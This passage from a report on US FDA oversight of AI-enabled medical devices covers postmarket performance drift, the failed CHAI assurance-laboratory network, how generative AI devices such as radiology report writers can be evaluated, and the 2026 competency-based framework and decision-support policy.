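- For premarket approval, a plan may be a condition of approval.

Most AI-enabled devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the FDA generally does not require a plan for devices cleared this way. Makers must still run a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but they may still miss gradual drift. In the X-ray example, the software would keep running normally, and each missed case might look like an isolated error.

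The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. It put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and in April 2026 device center director Michelle Tarver said the center still planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on October 1, 2026, the agency made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The guidance was still a draft 21 months after publication, and makers have had to plan around recommendations that may still change.

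### The 2025 request for comment

The FDA returned to the problem of drift in September 2025 with *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. The agency observed that makers mostly evaluate AI-enabled devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave after changes such as a hospital revising its clinical guidelines or staff using the software differently.

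The agency asked six groups of questions:

- which measures people use for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and over what period
- which tools they use to monitor devices, and how they balance automated checks with expert review
- where their data come from and how they deal with incomplete records
- what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline
- how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time
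- what obstacles and incentives they have met, and how they protect patients' privacy

The FDA was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinical settings. That was sensible, because the AILC diagram had already supplied plenty of general considerations, and the agency now needed evidence of what hospitals and companies could do. The X-ray example leaves open the questions about triggers and responses. A hospital with an uncertain 9-point decline has to decide whether to keep using the software, check more cases or switch it off, and waiting for better evidence could mean more missed patients.

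The request was not guidance and proposed no change in policy. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes the FDA as moving from its early idea of a special pathway for adaptive algorithms toward "comprehensive, prescriptive recommendations" for the whole lifecycle. "Comprehensive" is accurate for premarket evidence, but "prescriptive" is too strong for monitoring, because the agency was still asking others what worked.

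It is also unclear whether the FDA has enough legal power to require more. In 2024, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, recommended that the FDA identify any changes in the law it needed to oversee AI-enabled devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress later gave the FDA until 90 days after its fiscal 2026 funding passed to report on whether it needed new authority to monitor the devices' performance and patient safety after deployment. Some argue that its existing powers are sufficient. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) again sought advice on postmarket monitoring, this time in a discussion paper on generative AI devices.

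## Talks and articles on outside testing and generative AI

In his blog posts, Tazbaz left open who should keep checking medical AI once hospitals use it. He discussed this question in talks, interviews and two co-written articles in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. In the autumn of 2024 he also had to explain how the FDA would deal with generative AI, although nobody had yet applied to sell a device that used it.

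### Who should check AI in hospitals

An algorithm trained on patients in Boston may not work in Santa Fe, New Mexico, as Axios pointed out in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Tazbaz, FDA commissioner Robert Califf and their colleague Haider Warraich made a similar argument in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which *JAMA* first published online in October 2024. Most medical products are largely the same wherever hospitals use them, but an AI model's performance can depend on the setting. The three officials warned that the effort of repeatedly checking models "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme", according to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*.

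If 100 hospitals used each of the roughly 1,000 authorized devices, checking each device once a year at every hospital would require about 100,000 checks annually.

The officials wanted industry and others outside the FDA to do more of this work. They also worried that small developers would struggle to keep their models safe in many settings, and that health care companies would use AI to increase profits without improving anyone's health. A hospital that runs its own checks might well watch savings more closely than patients' health, because savings are easier to measure.

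Manufacturers could do some of the monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that Tazbaz, speaking at The MedTech Conference in Toronto on October 15, 2024, said people had been excited about what AI could do and had thought less about what happens after a product is built and integrated. His colleague Jessica Paulsen gave the example of Prenosis, which makes the first sepsis detection tool the FDA authorized. The agency required the company to have a plan for managing the tool's performance after sale. On *Medtech POV*, a podcast by the trade association AdvaMed, Tazbaz said that any law on medical AI should deal with postmarket monitoring.

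A manufacturer still depends on hospitals to tell it what happened to patients. Tazbaz discussed the hospitals' role in an interview at the health technology conference ViVE, posted on June 26, 2024. According to the summary by ViVE (2024), he explained why each health system decides whether to adopt a digital product based on the risk it is comfortable with. He also discussed how the digital divide could widen if health systems had to monitor these products on their own. A small rural hospital may not have the data scientists that a large teaching hospital could assign to this work.

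FDA Commissioner Robert Califf told the agency's advisers in November 2024 that he had "looked far and wide" and did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to the FDA transcript. He had explained part of the problem in a March speech, *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf to the Coalition for Health* (2024). Hospitals generally cannot follow patients systematically after they go home, so they may never learn whether a prediction was right.

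### How an assurance laboratory would work

Tazbaz had already co-written a *JAMA* article, published online in December 2023, that proposed one possible answer. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) called for a public-private partnership to support a network of assurance laboratories, which would test health AI models for developers and hospitals. Its nine authors also included Micky Tripathi, the federal government's national coordinator for health IT, and Brian Anderson, who became chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI).

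The proposal covered models that the FDA does not regulate, such as those for billing, scheduling and some early detection of disease. Two of the people promoting it, Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, listed five jobs for the network:

- test a model's technical performance and look for bias
- measure how well it works for different groups of patients
- study how usable it is in practice
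- simulate what would happen if a hospital acted on its output
- keep monitoring it after a hospital starts using it

The simulation matters because an accurate model can still do little good. Suppose a model flags 40 patients a day as likely to deteriorate, and eight of them do. If the hospital's emergency team can visit only ten of the 40 and cannot rank them, it will reach two of the eight on average. A laboratory could discover this before the hospital bought the software.

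The results would go into a public national registry, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*. Laboratories could also help developers correct problems. Shah and his co-authors considered alternatives, including laboratories run by the government, companies or individual hospitals, and suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

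In a 2024 interview, Tazbaz said the FDA lacked authority to regulate assurance laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. FDA reviewers could decide how much weight to give a laboratory's results when a company submitted them, but they would not review results for software outside the agency's remit. A laboratory that depended on developers' fees might be tempted to test their software leniently, and the FDA could not have shut it down.

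Califf compared the system he wanted to food safety, in which farms follow the rules without daily inspections. But farms have to obey federal food safety law, whereas hospitals and developers could have ignored the laboratories.

### CHAI and the charge of judging rivals

CHAI set out to build the network. Its members included health systems, startups and large technology companies, and Tazbaz and Tripathi sat on its board as nonvoting federal liaisons. In 2024, Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that Anderson expected about 30 laboratories that year and public report cards on the models they tested.

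Critics objected that established companies and hospitals would set the terms on which new competitors entered the market. Republican members of Congress warned the FDA in a letter on June 18, 2024, not to outsource its work to organizations that excluded small businesses from their governance. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that big corporations had an incentive to "seize the market under the guise of safety", according to Gizmodo. A startup might also have to show its intellectual property to a laboratory connected to a rival.

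Michael Pencina, a co-founder of CHAI, replied that large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on its board and that hundreds of startups were members, Fierce Healthcare reported. He said CHAI had no interest in pushing a particular regulation. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, told Congress that the agency might consider CHAI's work but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them."

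Pencina's figures counter the claim that technology companies controlled CHAI, but they don't resolve concerns about conflicts of interest. Hospitals can also have a financial stake in AI, as the head of the accreditation body URAC noted in OR Manager (2025). Even Halamka and Cerrato thought that laboratories run by large AI developers would be ethically questionable. A workable network would have needed rules to keep a laboratory from testing its own products or a competitor's. In October 2024, CHAI's members were still discussing how laboratories should disclose conflicts.

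Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board in July 2024, within about three weeks of the Republicans' letter. The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. CHAI's *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024) said instead that the two had resigned to avoid potential conflicts with the health department's own AI work. Tripathi confirmed that this was his reason, but Tazbaz's is unclear.

The laboratories never became a national network. In 2025 CHAI certified a partnership in which the company BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models on data from two medical schools. The partnership could not test how a model would perform at a particular hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, so it did not solve the Boston and Santa Fe problem.

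In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson later called the laboratory idea a misstep. He had expected hospitals to want testing before they bought a product, but they were more interested in monitoring afterward. One wealthy hospital told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI instead began to promote companies that help hospitals manage their AI.

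In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary publicly rejected CHAI's role. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its technology backers the power to regulate startups. They refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

The officials exaggerated, because CHAI had no legal power over anyone. But federal officials had helped write the proposal and then sat on the board of the group carrying it out, so it was reasonable to ask whether CHAI had the government's implicit backing. The laboratories had, by Anderson's account, already collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, and the op-ed ended any prospect that the administration would revive them.

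Smaller projects have continued, including one that the American College of Radiology described at the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting. Its 15 pilot sites were supplying data so that each could compare its AI tools' performance with national benchmarks. This is closer to what hospitals told Anderson they wanted, and a radiology society has a narrower task than a body judging every kind of health AI.

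### Why generative AI is harder to test

MedTech Dive reported that Tazbaz called generative AI "a completely different type of product" at the Toronto conference. He said the FDA had to think about postmarket monitoring because the technology adapts, though a developer can freeze a generative model. He made a better argument on November 20, 2024, at the first meeting of the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the FDA. He said that traditional AI predicts or classifies, whereas generative AI produces new outputs.

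His address was short and mostly introduced the agenda. Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that studies imaging and software, explained the technical problem using the example of a device that writes a radiology report from a scan. Testers can count the right answers when software can only answer "urgent" or "not urgent", but there are many ways to word a correct report and many kinds of errors a report can contain.

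Badano described three ways to evaluate such a device:

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Testers run models on the same cases and score them by preset measures | Allows direct comparison on a large scale | Developers may tune a model to the test |
| Expert evaluation | Clinicians judge the answers | Catches errors that matter to patients | Takes a lot of work, and clinicians disagree |
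| Model-based evaluation | Another AI model checks the answers under human oversight | Covers many more answers | Both models may make the same mistakes |

An automatic score can miss a dangerous error. If the correct report is "small pleural effusion on the right" and the device writes "left", five of the six words match, but a doctor could treat the wrong side of the chest. Badano's team was developing an AI evaluator that would check a report's facts with a series of yes-or-no questions.

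A device takes more work to test if it can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a device has a 2% chance of making a serious error each time it reads a particular scan. A tester who runs the scan once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Even after 50 independent runs, the chance of never seeing the error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. These figures cover only one scan, and users may give the device inputs that no tester thought of.

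Many generative devices also rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and the device maker adapts. The maker may not know what data the model was trained on. If the other company changes the model, the maker's earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What the advisory committee recommended

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to describe exactly who would use a device, where, and whether a human would check its output. It also wanted them to report how often the device's output contains made-up information, how serious its errors are and how much its answers vary, and to propose a monitoring plan before sale. If a maker could not find out what was in a foundation model, the committee wanted the maker to find ways to reduce the resulting uncertainty.

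For hospital use, the committee suggested a limited rollout before a wide one, automated checks for drift and invented information, and a shared system for reporting problems. Members wanted users to know when they were dealing with generative AI, and worried that its humanlike answers would encourage people to trust it too much. They thought training clinicians was important but might not be enough.

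Peter Elkin, a medical informatics professor, and Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, disagreed about how far the FDA should go in controlling uses of generative AI it had not authorized. Elkin suggested that the committee discuss banning those uses or monitoring them closely, because the models can do more than anyone has tested. Craven (2024) reported in *Generative AI* that Maddox thought it inappropriate for the FDA to dictate how clinicians use a product. Doctors may already prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved, but Elkin's concern deserves more attention than that comparison suggests, because a chatbot, unlike a drug, may offer advice on other diseases when a patient asks.

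### Testing a device's competency

In August 2026 the DHCoE, now under Rick Abramson, led a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers many of the same problems. The FDA suggested rating risk by both how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that explains a test result to a patient would usually need less evidence than one that adjusts a drug dose by itself.

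The agency also suggested a "competency-based" approach inspired by how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, reasoning and safety. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. In one option, shadow deployment, the radiology device would write reports alongside radiologists, but no one would use its reports for patient care. Eglovitch (2026) explained in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that reviewers would judge the finished device as users will encounter it, not just the foundation model inside it.

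The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam can test just a sample of a doctor's knowledge because examiners have a fair idea of what else a person who passes will know. A model may answer a very hard question correctly and then fail an easy one, so reviewers can infer less from a good score. The confirmation stage is therefore the more important part of the proposal.

The FDA suggested confidential master files for foundation models, which would let a model's developer voluntarily give the agency information it did not want to share with device makers. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compared this to a company that makes drug capsules and wants to keep its recipe secret. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model, and the device maker would still have to show that its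 product was safe and effective. The files would help with the problem the committee raised, but only if developers chose to take part.

Legal critics question whether the FDA has the authority to do all this. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly left open whether the agency's existing powers are sufficient. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thought the premarket ideas fit existing processes but the postmarket ones might need new authority. She also found that the benchmark and confirmation stages were essentially ordinary device testing under new names. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that others raised concerns about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

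The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices before they are sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz said the device center had suggested such a trade before but had been reluctant to make it. The agency is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices generally, announced in December 2025. Selected makers of devices for chronic conditions can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorization, while they collect data from real use. The trade makes sense only if somebody can detect harm quickly and withdraw the device, which Califf's remarks about hospitals give reason to doubt.

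The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part view of risk but warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products and discourage investment. Covington (2026) said formal guidance could still be several steps away.

### Decision support and the case for lighter rules

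These proposals apply only to software that counts as a device. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that advises clinicians. Under its 2022 guidance, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the program meets the other conditions for exemption. For example, the doctor must be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

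Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, had argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in February 2025 for lighter rules. He thought the 2022 policy discouraged makers of electronic health records from adding useful AI, because their products might then need FDA review. He believed the agency should not require premarket review of tools that give doctors more information but leave the decision to them. He had also urged Congress in 2024 to update the FDA's rules for medical AI.

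Gottlieb's case depends on doctors noticing when the software is wrong. At the November 2024 meeting, the cancer doctor Danielle Bitterman warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on language models and that existing benchmarks did not reflect real clinical work, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024). Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf also wanted industry, academics and the FDA to develop better tools for assessing safety. Researchers could test Gottlieb's assumption by giving doctors some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept. Without good evidence of this kind for a particular tool, a doctor's presence is a weak reason to exempt it.

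The FDA has kept Tazbaz's emphasis on monitoring AI throughout its use, but the government has abandoned the outside laboratories he supported. Their absence matters more under the January 2026 policy, because hospitals can now use more decision support software without FDA review and have to judge for themselves whether it works.
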